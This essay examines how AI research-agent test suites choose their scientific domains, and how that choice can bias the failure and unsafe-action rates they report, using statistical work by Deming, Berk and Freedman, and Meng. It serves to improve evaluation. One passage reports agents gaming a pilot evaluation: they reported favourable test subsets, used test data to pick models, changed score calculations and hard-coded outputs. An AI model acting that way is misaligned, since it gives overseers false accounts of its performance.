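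Weights based on paper counts depend on who or what sorts the papers into domains, even though they look the most objective. In October 2026 OpenAlex replaced the classifier that assigns works to topics. The list of topics stayed the same, but works moved between them. In a test on random works, the new classifier's main topic matched the choice of two AI judges 82% of the time, against 25% for the old one. OpenAlex admits that this test favours the new classifier. On arXiv papers, where authors choose the category themselves, agreement with them on the broad field rose only from 75% to 83%. An evaluator who weighted domains by paper counts in September and again in November could therefore get different average scores for the same agent, even if science had not changed.

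OpenAlex counts also have smaller problems. About 10% of works have no topic. Catalogue records, including logs from fusion experiments, inflate the counts of a few topics unless the user filters them out. Each work counts towards only one main subfield, so a paper on the statistics of cancer trials adds to the weight of either statistics or cancer research, though an agent would need to be good at both. Papers are also an imperfect measure of research activity. Bentham and Srikumar point out that the published literature contains too many positive, clean findings to be a random sample of scientific inquiry. An agent will spend some of its time on unsuccessful projects, where the right answer is that the data are insufficient to answer the question.

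### Fields that don't exist yet

All these lists and weights describe research that people have already done. A laboratory that adopts an agent will use it on future research, some of it in fields that nobody has named yet.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought his profession badly neglected this difference. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) distinguished two kinds of study. An enumerative study guides action on a fixed set of existing things, as when a buyer samples a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. An analytic study guides action on the process that will produce future things. A trial of two wheat varieties is analytic because the farmer cares only about the next harvest.

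Deming told them apart by imagining a 100% sample. A buyer who assayed all the ore would know its value, apart from errors in the assay, but a farmer who had grown both varieties on every acre last year would still not have settled which to plant next year.

Suppose an evaluator tested an agent in all 4,516 OpenAlex topics. That would fully establish how often this version of the agent fails on these tasks in these topics, but it wouldn't settle whether a university should give the agent to its scientists for the next three years. New fields will appear in that time, and a list built from citations can't include a field until its papers have begun to cite each other. Bentham and Srikumar's taxonomy has a subdomain called "AI Safety and Robustness", which few people would have thought to list in 2000. Agents may also create fields by making some kinds of research cheap enough to attempt for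 the first time, and those fields would have few human experts to notice an agent's mistakes.

Deming wrote that no statistical method can extrapolate from a drug trial to longer use of the drug or to other patients, or from a field trial to other soils and climates. Only knowledge of the subject can do that. He quoted an airline's claim that nine aircraft would have had 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" by the time they entered service, and asked how past tests could cover every future condition. Afterward, he required the experts he worked with to state in advance the range of stresses they would test, and he told them the results would hold only within that range.

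He also gave an example of how knowledge of the subject can fill this gap. Two years of tests on a railway that carried iron ore showed that the number of loaded cars in a train had little relation to the average weight of ore per car. The railway's engineers and accountants could use this result because their knowledge of the railway made them confident that it would still hold the next year. Statistical theory could not have justified that confidence. For research agents, the equivalent would be knowing why an agent fails. If it mostly fails where it has no easy way to check its answers, a scientist can judge something about how it will do in a new field from how easily answers can be checked there.

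Deming's warning matters more for decisions about the more distant future. A hospital deciding whether to keep the same agent on the same kinds of task for another month is close to the enumerative case.

Deming also saw value in convenient samples. Much scientific knowledge comes from places like Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station that he described as a place of convenience. If a properly randomised trial there finds a large difference between two treatments, it shows that the treatments differ, even if nobody farms under those conditions again. Similarly, a large gap between two agents on a conveniently chosen suite is information about the agents, though the gap may shrink or reverse in other domains. For analytic studies, he recommended starting with extremes, such as regions with widely different climates. An evaluator worried about future fields might therefore do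 better to pick ten domains that differ as much as possible than to draw ten at random from today's list.

### One project in several classes

Even if everyone agrees on the list of domains, a laboratory with a single project still has to decide which domain's failure rate to use. Suppose it wants an agent to model the evolution of a plant virus from public gene sequences. The project counts as virology, as plant science and as purely computational work on public data, and the agent's failure rates in those three classes might be 40%, 15% and 8%.

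Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class is used. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the problem arise for several accounts of probability, including some that treat it as a degree of belief, and not just for those that define it as frequency in a class, as is usually assumed. He thinks the remaining accounts avoid the problem by giving almost no guidance about which probabilities to hold.

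Hájek answers by treating all probability as conditional. The project then has only conditional failure probabilities, one given that it is virology and another given that it is computational, and these no longer contradict each other. But the laboratory still has to decide which one to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

A natural rule is to use the narrowest class that fits, here computational plant virology, but narrow classes seldom have any test results. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, replies that one can often estimate the rate in a narrow class from the known rate in a wider one, using the same principles by which one reasons from a class to one of its members. This is reasonable when the laboratory knows nothing that sets the narrow class apart. It is of limited help here because the project falls within three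 wider classes with three different rates. To choose between them, somebody has to judge which shared features matter for failure, and conditional exchangeability depends on the same judgement.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for people who make large numbers of predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. A company that records the outcomes of thousands of agent tasks could check its predictions within many overlapping classes and correct the inaccurate ones. That would improve its predictions for fields in the records, but it couldn't check or correct predictions for a field with no recorded outcomes.

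### Imaginary and stipulated populations

Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician, and the statistician David Freedman objected to calculating standard errors without naming a population, a habit they saw in research on crime and punishment. The habit is tempting when there are so many choices to make. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2001), they take the example of a researcher who has data on the women living in one shelter for victims of domestic violence and wants to know how many would like restraining orders. They consider three ways to treat the data.

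1. The researcher can treat the women as the whole population. The result then describes them exactly and implies nothing about anybody else.
2. The researcher can name a real population, such as everyone who stayed in any of the area's shelters over the past year, and assume that these women are a random sample from it.
3. The researcher can assume that the women are a random sample from all the residents whom the same social processes could have produced.

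Berk and Freedman say that the population in the third case is imaginary. Nobody could list its members, even with unlimited money, and it is defined circularly, as whatever population would make the data a random sample. They conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

They raise the same objection to meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies, when its users treat the studies as draws from a larger collection of potential studies. Which potential studies, they ask, and if the answer is all possible ones, under what assumptions about future government spending? This carries over to research agents almost word for word. An evaluator who puts a standard error on the average of ten convenient domains, and explains that they stand for "research domains in general", ought to be able to say which ones, in which decade and with what instruments. (Statisticians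 do have uses for hypothetical populations, called superpopulations, but these belong to an explicit model that other people can criticise.)

A defender of the evaluator can reply that a population doesn't have to be imaginary, because someone can define one with a list that outsiders could inspect. A hospital's deployment plan might name 30 fields and the number of tasks expected in each. A company's usage log might hold every research task its customers gave the agent last year.

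This answers the charge of circularity as long as the definition doesn't depend on the test suite. A simple check is whether someone who had never seen the suite could decide if a given field belongs to the population. They could for the hospital's 30 fields but not for "computational fields like the ones we tested", so that second population is imaginary again.

But naming a real population only moves the evaluator from the third case to the second, where the population exists but the sample isn't random. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, ask researchers to state both the population their sample came from and the one they want to generalise to. For an agent suite, the first might be papers whose authors were willing to help, and the second the hospital's plan. Stating the second doesn't make the first a random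 sample of it. Hirschauer and colleagues allow exceptions where researchers can show that the departure from random sampling doesn't matter, or can correct for it, but the evaluator would have to do one or the other.

Even if a suite looks representative, its standard error can be misleading when the choice of one domain influences the choice of the next. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers who are more likely to cite an offender for a violation if they have just cited another offender. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure in their simulation is 5.8. Suite builders who get one domain working and then add a similar one could create the same kind of dependence.

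Usage logs also underrepresent the domains where an agent fails, because people stop using it there. If chemists give up on the agent in March, the log for the rest of the year contains very little chemistry, which lowers the average failure rate. That average is still right for a company that expects the same customers to keep doing the same things, but it is too low for a university that plans to give the agent to all its departments, including chemistry. A deployment plan avoids this bias, but scientists may use the agent for work that the plan didn't anticipate.

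A stipulated population is most useful for showing how much of it the suite leaves out. Suppose the suite covers six of the hospital's 30 fields, these account for 45% of the expected tasks, and the agent fails 10% of the time in them. If those rates hold in use and we assume nothing about the other 24 fields, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.5% (if the agent never fails in the other fields) to 59.5% (if it always does). If the tested fields made up 95% of the expected tasks, the range would be 9.5% to 14.5%, and the hospital could decide with hardly any inference about the untested fields.

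## How domains are chosen for agent test suites

Most people who build test suites start from published papers, or from scientists willing to help, and look for problems that an agent can attempt and somebody can grade. They rarely start from a list of fields like the hospital's, so the domains in the finished suite are whichever fields those problems come from.

### From 5,500 papers to 90 tasks

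*NatureBench*, by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), documents this process in unusual detail. Each task comes from a paper in a Nature-family journal that claimed the best result so far on a scientific prediction problem, such as finding cancer-related genes in biological networks. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method, and has four hours to match or beat the published score.

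Wang and colleagues chose the journals first, looking for ones that cover machine learning for science and whose papers report numerical records and use data outsiders can obtain. They picked ten, including *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Nature Energy* and *Nature Neuroscience*, and collected their papers from 2022 to 2025.

| Step | Papers left |
| --- | --- |
| Everything collected from the ten journals | about 5,500 |
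| Research articles only, without news, editorials or reviews | about 2,500 |
| Articles that passed three filters | about 200 |
| Articles whose data the team obtained and checked | about 180 |
| Articles turned into working tasks | about 160 |
| Tasks left after trial runs with AI agents | 90 |

The three filters removed 92% of the research articles.

1. The paper's main contribution has to contain a machine-learning task that the team can extract. This excludes laboratory experiments, pure theory, hardware and anything that needs physical interaction. It also excludes papers that use machine learning only as an auxiliary tool.
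2. The paper has to claim the best result on some measure of quality, and a program has to be able to compute that measure without human judgement. Records for speed, cost or interpretability don't count.
3. All the data have to be public, with no application or login, and take up no more than 50 gigabytes.

Three invented papers show how much this leaves out. A team that develops a better battery electrolyte at the bench fails the first filter. A team that predicts protein structures as accurately as before at a tenth of the cost fails the second. A team that predicts sepsis from hospital records fails the third if outsiders need ethical approval to see the records. Scientists might want an agent's help with any of these projects. (The published figures combine the three filters, so they don't show which one removed the most papers.)

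Four of the ten journals ended up with no tasks. They appear to be *Nature Materials*, *Nature Energy*, *Nature Genetics* and *Nature Neuroscience*, since Wang and colleagues mention tasks from the other six. Three journals supply 78 of the 90 tasks, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* alone supplies 36. The suite may still cover a missing journal's field, because a genomics paper, for example, can also appear in *Nature Methods*. Still, the list of ten source journals is a misleading guide to what the suite tests.

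The team sorted the tasks into six domains: cellular omics (large-scale measurement of the molecules in cells), protein biology, biomedical modelling, physical modelling, molecular design and relational reasoning. Relational reasoning sounds more like a type of machine-learning problem than a field of science. Judging by the published percentages, cellular omics has 31 tasks and relational reasoning has five, so an overall score depends about six times as much on the first as on the second.

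### Using agents to inspect the tasks

An AI agent also carried out every stage of the pipeline that built *NatureBench*, and people confirmed the most important corrections. The team made the final cut, from about 160 tasks to 90, by having Claude Opus 4.6 attempt every task and looking into what went wrong. Some tasks leaked their answers, some lacked data, and in others the target was a simple function of the inputs.

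The team then had Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro try to reproduce the methods from the original papers, to test whether each task came with everything a solver would need. After human review, the team dropped 45 tasks at this step and repaired 17.

Both models are also among the twelve that *NatureBench* scores. This makes the selection of tasks somewhat circular, but the team didn't keep only the tasks that these models found easy. It also kept tasks on which a model had done badly for legitimate reasons. On 55 of the final 90 tasks, neither model could reproduce the published result to within 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to limits on time and computing power and to the models' simplifying the methods.

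A model may expose defects only in tasks it understands well enough to make progress on. Tasks from fields that both models know poorly might then keep more of their defects, and those defects would cause some of agents' later failures in those fields.

### From 497 papers to ten benchmarks

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, built a suite called AGENT4SCI from benchmarks that other scientists had published. The agent gets a benchmark, the code for its best published model, and 12 hours on eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs) to improve on that model.

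The team describes its selection in full for one source, the 497 papers in the 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out 207 papers about a scientific or technical domain. It then scored these on seven criteria, and 70 met all of them. Two human reviewers re-checked the 70 and kept 40, and a closer reading of the papers and their code left ten.

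The seven criteria were:

- separate test data, or a defensible way to create them;
- data that fit into 512 gigabytes of storage;
- a baseline model that trains within six hours on one GPU;
- a task that involves training a model at all;
- room to improve on the best published result;
- test data that resemble the validation data, which the agent uses to check its progress;
- open code and data.

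Zhong and colleagues also report how many of the 207 papers met each criterion, so the effect of their rules is easier to see than in *NatureBench*. The hardest criteria to meet were the limit on training time, which 43% of papers passed, and the rule about similar data, which 53% passed. Sixty papers failed only one criterion, so a somewhat longer time limit might have produced a noticeably different suite.

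The rule about similar data exists because an agent can't tell whether its changes are helping if the validation and test data differ too much. But some scientific problems are hard because new cases differ from old ones, as when a forecaster has to predict harvests in a warmer climate than any on record. The rule makes such problems less likely to be included, although it allows the training data to differ from the validation and test data.

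Of the 30 papers rejected at the last stage, nine were about AI and not science, and another nine had tasks that were too narrow or peripheral. Most of the others had technical problems such as missing training code. The team dropped a few otherwise plausible candidates to keep the mix of domains diverse.

Zhong and colleagues then added ten benchmarks from other places, including earlier years of NeurIPS and an astronomy journal. They call these "curated", and the funnel doesn't cover them. The full suite has 20 benchmarks in 11 domains. Five of the benchmarks are in bioengineering, while biology, cosmology, genomics, geology and neuroscience have one each.

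Both teams put more effort into catching wrongly accepted papers than wrongly rejected ones. Wang and colleagues ran a second review of every paper that passed their filters, and the human reviewers of AGENT4SCI re-checked the 70 candidates with full marks. This makes sense for someone building a test suite, because including one bad task distorts the score and leaving out one good task does not. But wrongly rejected papers also affect which fields the suite covers. The nine papers that weren't science had passed an automatic classifier, two reviewers and a check on seven criteria. The classifier may also have rejected papers it should have kept, and neither team describes a step that would have caught those mistakes.

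### Starting from people or from a list of fields

Other teams started by consulting scientists. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find mechanisms that explain puzzling observations. Its team asked 15 scientists from eight domains where AI could help, then built the suite with ten of those scientists. They looked for important problems that were only partly solved, and gave each problem a software environment in which an agent could run experiments.

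The resulting suite has 26 problems in six domains: ten in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry. An average over the problems therefore gives neuroscience ten times the weight of chemistry. This is probably because the neuroscientists had more problems to offer, not because anybody judged neuroscience to be ten times as important.

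For *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics to propose tasks from published papers or their own private projects. They received 647 proposals and admitted 98. Other experts checked whether each task was valid, realistic and complete, and whether an agent could find a shortcut. In pilot runs, the team then checked that agents could complete the tasks and that it could grade them.

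Lee and colleagues chose papers for *Into the Unknown* that had recruitable authors and experiments that run in code. The papers also had to be relevant to the research of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and, if published in 2024 or earlier, well cited. The team made one exception, adding a paper on physics-informed neural networks with no national-laboratory author because the suite had nothing on that topic.

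*EurekaBench* and *Into the Unknown* have four authors in common, and both include plasma physics, a fairly small field. An evaluator who pooled the two suites as independent samples of science would overestimate how much of science they cover.

In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) listed 100 narrow, active research areas in computer science, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine. They scored 40 of them intensively, eight per discipline, which they chose by a "fixed deterministic rule". Such a rule stops anyone from picking favourites at that step if the team sets it before seeing results. It isn't a random draw, though, because the other 60 areas had no chance of selection, and people had chosen the original 100.

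Mo and colleagues could include fields that depend heavily on experiments because their agents only have to propose a hypothesis, in a paragraph of 80 to 150 words, and nobody has to test it. This gave them a wide choice of fields, but they evaluate only a small part of research.

The table compares these suites with *ResearchClawBench*, which screened published papers for research value, and with *InfiniteScienceGym*, the simulated-data benchmark by Bentham and Srikumar.

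| Suite | Stated rule | Source list | Random step | Who chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ResearchClawBench* | Clear question, accessible data, high research value | Published papers, with no list given | None described | Domain experts |
| *EurekaBench* | Important and only partly solved | None; discussions with scientists | None described | The team and ten scientists |
| *SciWorkBench* | Valid, realistic, complete, possible to run and grade | 647 proposals | None described | Experts proposed tasks and other experts reviewed them |
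| *AgentIdeaBench* | Narrow, active areas, then eight per discipline by a fixed rule | The team's own list of 100 areas | None; the rule is deterministic | The team |
| *Into the Unknown* | Relevant to national laboratories, willing author, code only, well cited if older | Papers by scientists the team could recruit | None described | The team and ten scientists |
| *InfiniteScienceGym* | Draw a field, then a domain, then a subdomain | The team's own taxonomy of 780 subdomains | Yes | A random-number generator |

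*InfiniteScienceGym* is the only one of these test suites that draws its domains at random. Once it has drawn a subdomain, a small language model invents a research project, along with folders and tables of data. The agent then answers questions about the tables, such as the median amount of glucose left in certain fermentation runs.

Because the draw is random, results on a sample of projects can support a claim about all 780 subdomains in the taxonomy, but only about the projects that a small language model invents from the subdomains' names. A simulated virology project and a simulated ecology project are both folders of made-up numbers, so much of what might make an agent fail in real virology is missing. Nineteen experts found the simulated projects plausible, but these experts covered only six of the 22 fields. Bentham and Srikumar present their benchmark as a complement to suites with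 real data, for testing things that are hard to control with real data, and it seems well suited to that.

### Features that help a field get in

Five features make a field more likely to end up in suites like these.

- **Public data.** The rules for *NatureBench* and AGENT4SCI require it, and *ResearchClawBench* requires accessible data. This counts against fields that rely on patient records or trade secrets. It can also change a task within a field. One benchmark in AGENT4SCI is about mapping terraced farmland from images taken from above, but licensing terms kept the images of five countries out of the public test set. Those regions had the hardest terrain, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that their absence raises the baseline model's score by about ten points.
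- **Automatic scoring.** *NatureBench* needs a number that a program can compute. Several other suites let an AI judge grade the agent's work against a checklist, which admits more kinds of task. But somebody still has to write down in advance what a good answer would contain, and that is difficult in exploratory work.
- **Low computing cost.** *NatureBench* and *EurekaBench* allow at most one GPU and four hours per task, so a full climate simulation has little chance. Lee and colleagues are an exception. They provided eight GPUs for each of six papers and set no time limit.
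- **Experts at hand.** Fields get into *EurekaBench*, *SciWorkBench* and *Into the Unknown* when someone in them knows the builders, or at least answers their emails, and has time to help.
- **Resemblance to machine learning.** *NatureBench* and AGENT4SCI require it. It also turns up where no rule asks for it: scientific machine learning accounts for three of the 15 papers in *Into the Unknown*, and several of the others apply machine learning to chemistry and materials.

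These features tend to occur together. Protein science has large public databases, numerical measures of success and many researchers who use machine learning, so it appears in many suites. A field with none of these features can be missing from every suite, so an evaluator who adds a sixth or seventh may learn little about it.

None of the eight suites asks an agent to carry out a physical experiment. *SciWorkBench* covers experimental science, but its agents analyse existing data. The seven suites built around real research also have no domain for the social sciences, which make up about a third of the topics in OpenAlex. Some of this is deliberate, since most of these teams set out to study the natural sciences. Suites for social science do exist, including REPRO-Bench, which Wang and colleagues list with 112 tasks. But people who use scores from the seven suites as evidence about research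 in general may not notice the gap.

### When the developer picks the domains

Another problem arises when the company that trains an agent also chooses the test domains. Suppose a company sees genomics as an important market. It collects genomics data, hires biologists to write training tasks, and later asks the same biologists to write test tasks. The agent does well on genomics because the company focused on it, and genomics is in the suite for the same reason. Fields the company neglected in training are also missing from the test. Even if nobody cheated and every test task is new to the agent, its score is a poor guide to the neglected fields.

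The company also sees how the agent performs during development, while readers see only the final list of domains. If an early version does badly in ecology, the company can leave out the ecology tasks because they "aren't ready yet", and may sincerely believe it.

AGENT4SCI has some of these features. All four authors belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sorted and screened the papers, helped prepare the tasks, ran the final evaluations and audited the results. It was also one of the four agents tested, and its mean improvement of 10.4% was the highest. Another Claude model reached 9.6%, Google's Gemini 6.8% and OpenAI's Codex 4.4%.

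There are good reasons not to read this as favouritism. People made the final decisions on which benchmarks to admit, and outside scientists had created the benchmarks for their own purposes. Three other agents re-audited half of the runs, and their verdicts agreed with the original ones. Zhong and colleagues also say that scores vary too much between runs for the suite to rank agents.

I would worry more about the screening. A model that struggles to understand papers in some field may reject more of them by mistake, and it may also do worse research in that field. The suite would then lose the fields where the model is weakest.

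In the same project, the team also used its test suite to improve agents. After studying how agents fell short on AGENT4SCI, the team wrote three sets of extra instructions, for example to check every hour whether the agent was still trying new ideas. With these, Claude Opus's mean improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% on the same 20 benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues warn that the instructions may be overfitted to the suite's domains and to Claude models. Codex's improvement also rose, from 4.4% to 8.1%, which suggests that the instructions don't only suit Claude. But Codex was working on the same benchmarks, so its result isn't evidence that the instructions would help in other domains.

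*SciWorkBench* comes mostly from researchers at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Qwen3.8-Max finished third of 13 agents overall, behind agents based on OpenAI and Anthropic models, and first in physics. Any advantage it gained from Alibaba's role in choosing the tasks was not enough to place it first overall.

Having outsiders choose the domains solves this problem only temporarily. Wang and colleagues hope eventually to turn their tasks and pipeline into training data for future agents, and Lee and colleagues offer their suite as a testbed for training better agents. Once developers train an agent on a suite's domains, those domains differ from the rest of science in a way that affects the agent's failure rate, even if outsiders chose them fairly.

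### The case for the filters

Builders can answer complaints about their filters with the strong argument that scores would mean very little without them. In a pilot study by Zhong and colleagues, agents worked on 12 tasks with the code and data just as the scientists had released them, and seriously gamed the evaluation on five. They reported results for a favourable part of the test data, used test data to choose their models, changed how the score was calculated, or wrote the final outputs directly into the code. Vague scoring rules and missing data splits made this easier.

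*NatureBench* is a similar case. The team dropped about 70 of the roughly 160 tasks after trial runs, even though all of them had already been through 36 automated checks. If the team had drawn 90 of the 2,500 research articles at random and forced each into the same format, many of the tasks would have had no gradable answer. The measured failure rate would then have included the builders' mistakes as well as the agents'.

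Filters also make results reproducible, since other laboratories can repeat a test if the data are public and the computing costs are modest. People mostly use these suites to compare agents, so reproducibility matters a great deal. Zhong and colleagues stress that the benchmarks they rejected weren't worse, but "target a different scenario than ours".

Another possible defense of the filters is that they favor the fields where people will use the agents. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted science is concentrating on data-rich subfields. If that continues, a suite full of data-rich fields may match actual use better than a random sample of all scientific fields. This is a reasonable argument for a company that weights domains by expected use.

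Most builders also claim only that their suites are broad or varied.

| Suite | How its builders describe its range |
| --- | --- |
| *NatureBench* | "the breadth and representativeness of its coverage" |
| AGENT4SCI | "breadth across both scientific domains and ML task types" |
| *ResearchClawBench* | "covering diverse scientific questions and data modalities" |
| *EurekaBench* | "a cross-domain benchmark" |
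| *SciWorkBench* | "broad coverage of common experimental-science subfields" |
| *AgentIdeaBench* | "The five disciplines serve as measurement coverage" |
| *Into the Unknown* | "across domains including quantum computing, plasma physics" |
| *InfiniteScienceGym* | "a hierarchical taxonomy broadly covering empirical science" |

A suite has good coverage if it includes something from each of many fields. It is representative if results on it are close to what one would find across the target population. A suite can have good coverage without being representative. A zoo, for example, covers the animal kingdom quite well, but the average weight of its animals is a very poor estimate of the average for all animals.

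Only Wang and colleagues describe their tasks as representative. In support, they break down the 90 tasks by journal, scientific domain, type of machine-learning problem and type of contribution. This breakdown shows that the tasks are varied, but to show that they are representative, the team would have to compare it with the same breakdown of a larger population, such as the 2,500 research articles they started from.

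Zhang and colleagues also claim more than coverage. They write that their overall scores "measure whether agents can generalize across experimental domains", but the scores come from only four domains. Mo and colleagues are the most careful, saying they "advance no scientific claim" within any of their five disciplines.

Test suite builders can describe their domains modestly and still draw conclusions about science as a whole. Geng and colleagues, for example, conclude that current agents lack "the fundamental ability to discover meaningful insights independently". They may well be right, but their evidence is 26 problems, ten of them in neuroscience.

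## How selection makes tested domains differ from untested ones

Most builders of agent test suites favour fields with public data, automatic scoring and experts who are easy to reach. This selection distorts the results only if these features are also related to how often the agent fails in a field.

Suppose that 100 of 250 fields have public data, and that a suite draws all its domains from those 100. If the agent fails 20% of the time whether or not a field's data are public, this selection rule does not bias the result. But if it fails 10% of the time in fields with public data and 30% of the time in the rest, the suite's measured failure rate will be about 10%, while the average across all 250 fields is 22%. The same reasoning applies to other selection rules. A team that only recruits experts within an hour of its office will probably get a fair average, unless the office is in a biotech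 cluster and the agent is especially good at biotech.

### Why agents may do better where people test them

Fields that put their data online tend to put papers, code and tutorials online too, and language models are trained on all of these. An agent's training data may include thousands of genomics analyses but hardly any from a field that keeps its data in hospital archives. Benchmark builders who require public data would then be picking the fields in which the agent has had the most training.

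Automatic scoring has a similar effect, because if a program can grade an answer, an agent can often write a similar program to check its work before submitting. Automatic scoring also favours tidy problems within a field, since they are easier to grade. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what frontier AI models can do, lists differences between its test tasks and real work, including how well defined a task is, how messy it is, and how much it depends on prior knowledge of a project. A test suite can therefore understate how often agents fail, even in the fields it covers.

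Developers can also train their models on the kinds of task that appear in suites. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR says it is hard to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than AI companies' own training environments, but evaluators would have to do so to avoid overestimating real performance. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time in every domain, and a year of training on ten tested domains lowers its failure rate in those ten to 10%. The suite's scores will show a large improvement that hasn't happened in the other 240 domains.

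Training agents in tested domains might even make them worse in untested ones. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) report preliminary experiments in which reinforcement learning raised agents' scores in the environments they practised in and lowered them in others. For their main study, they trained a small language model in one of four simulated environments at a time (online shopping, a box-pushing puzzle, household chores and a science laboratory) and tested it in the other three. They also found that when a model first studied worked examples from some domains, its performance in those domains held up through later training on other things, but dropped sharply in domains the examples had left out.

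One result from Liu and colleagues makes it harder to guess which untested fields will benefit from training. The household and laboratory environments involve similar tasks, such as finding and using objects, but training on the box-pushing puzzle improved laboratory performance more than training on household chores did. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism and similar wording mattered less than how much information the agent had to process and how much planning it had to do. They tested one small model in four toy environments, so this is weak evidence about research agents, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that an agent trained on genomics will do well at proteomics.

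### When builders look for failure

Selection can also make an agent look worse than it is. A test that every agent passes is useless for comparing them, so builders look for problems that agents still fail. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, and that this may bias its results. AGENT4SCI required room for improvement, and *EurekaBench* sought problems that scientists had only partly solved. If some fields contain more of these problems than others, a test suite will overrepresent fields where agents fail.

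A safety team that can afford to test five domains will probably start with virology and toxic chemistry, because an unsafe action there could do the most harm. This is a sensible way to look for unsafe actions. But if agents also act unsafely more often in those fields, the average across the five domains will overstate how common unsafe actions are across all research.

The direction of the bias can change over time. Builders who choose tasks just beyond today's models expect models to be able to do them soon. A suite of such tasks may overstate how often agents fail when it is released, and later overstate how fast agents are improving in general.

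Most suites mix both kinds of selection. *NatureBench* requires public data, which probably favours agents, but agents must also match the best published result, which doesn't favour them. Nobody can tell from the rules alone which effect is larger.

### How large the error can be

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. Applied to domains, it is

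tested mean − population mean = r × √((1 − f)/f) × s.

Here f is the share of the population's domains that the evaluator tested. Across the whole population, s is the standard deviation of the failure rates, and r is the correlation between being tested and the failure rate. The correlation is negative if the evaluator tended to test domains where the agent rarely fails.

The derivation takes four steps.

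1. Give each domain a marker, R, which is 1 if the evaluator tested it and 0 otherwise. The average of R over all domains is f.
2. Multiply each domain's failure rate by its R and average the results over all domains. Dividing this by f gives the tested mean.
3. Subtract the population mean. What remains is the covariance between R and the failure rate, divided by f.
4. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is r × √(f(1 − f)) × s, and dividing by f gives the formula.

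The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any suite, however its builders chose the domains. It assumes that the evaluator has measured the failure rate in each tested domain correctly. If the tasks in a domain are tidier than real work there, the formula does not account for the resulting error.

Suppose an evaluator tests 10 of 250 domains, with s = 0.20 and r = −0.10. Then f is 0.04, the square root is 4.9, and the error is −0.10 × 4.9 × 0.20, or about −0.10. The suite understates the average failure rate by about 10 percentage points.

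When an evaluator tests only a small share of the domains, even a strong preference for easy ones produces a small correlation, because most of the easy ones go untested as well. A correlation of −0.10, which would be negligible in many settings, can therefore reflect strong selection. In the example with public data, every tested domain came from the easier group and the suite was 12 points too low, yet r is only −0.12 if s is 0.20.

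Chance also produces some correlation. In random draws from 250 domains, r averages zero, but in a single draw it is typically about 0.06 above or below zero. An r of −0.10 is not much further from zero than chance could produce. However, errors from chance vary from one draw to the next, and readers can judge their likely size from the standard error. If a second team follows the same selection rules, it will probably make a similar error in the same direction, and the agreement between the two suites will look like confirmation.

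Adding more domains of the same kind doesn't help either, because as f grows, the square root in the formula shrinks but r moves further from zero. If the evaluator in the public-data example tests 20 domains instead of 10, all from the easier group, the square root falls from 4.9 to 3.4, r goes from −0.12 to −0.18, and the suite's estimate is still 12 points too low. The standard error also shrinks, so the wrong estimate looks more precise.

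Meng found an example of this in surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between taking part and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was only about −0.005. In a population of some 230 million eligible voters, that was enough to make answers from 2.3 million people only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. For a given correlation, the error grows, relative to ordinary sampling error, with the square root of the population's size. Lists of research domains are much shorter, so a correlation of −0.005 wouldn't matter, because it would cause an error of only about half a percentage point. A correlation of −0.10 would make the ten tested domains about as informative as four random ones.

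Meng also stresses that a dataset's quality depends on its purpose. A suite of purely computational fields might have an r close to zero for scientific errors but a clearly negative r for unsafe actions.

### Reversing a safety conclusion

Nobody knows r for a real suite, because calculating it requires the failure rates in untested domains. An evaluator can still work out how large r would have to be to change a decision.

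Say an agent acts unsafely in 5% of tasks in the tested domains, and a university will adopt it only if the average across all 250 domains is below 10%. The decision reverses if the suite is at least 5 points too low. Setting the error in the formula to −0.05 and solving for r gives

r = −0.05 / (√((1 − f)/f) × s).

With s at 0.20, the results are as follows.

| Domains tested, out of 250 | r that brings the overall average to 10% | Average in the untested domains |
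| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.05 | 10.2% |
| 50 | −0.13 | 11.3% |
| 125 | −0.25 | 15% |
| 200 | −0.50 | 30% |

With ten tested domains, a correlation of −0.05 is enough. Even a random draw would produce a correlation at least that negative about one time in five, so ten domains are a weak basis for this decision however the evaluator chooses them. With 200 tested domains, the agent would have to act unsafely six times as often in the untested domains as in the tested ones. This could happen if, for instance, all 50 untested domains need a laboratory, but someone would have to make a specific case for it.

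The weak point in this calculation is s, which covers the untested domains as well as the tested ones. An evaluator whose ten domains all came out between 3% and 7% might put s at about 0.02. The r needed to reverse the conclusion would then be about −0.5, which would make the conclusion look safe. But suppose the agent acts unsafely in 5% of tasks in 220 of the 240 untested fields, and in 70% of tasks in the other 20. The overall average is then just over 10%, and s is about 0.18, though nothing in the evaluator's ten results would show this.

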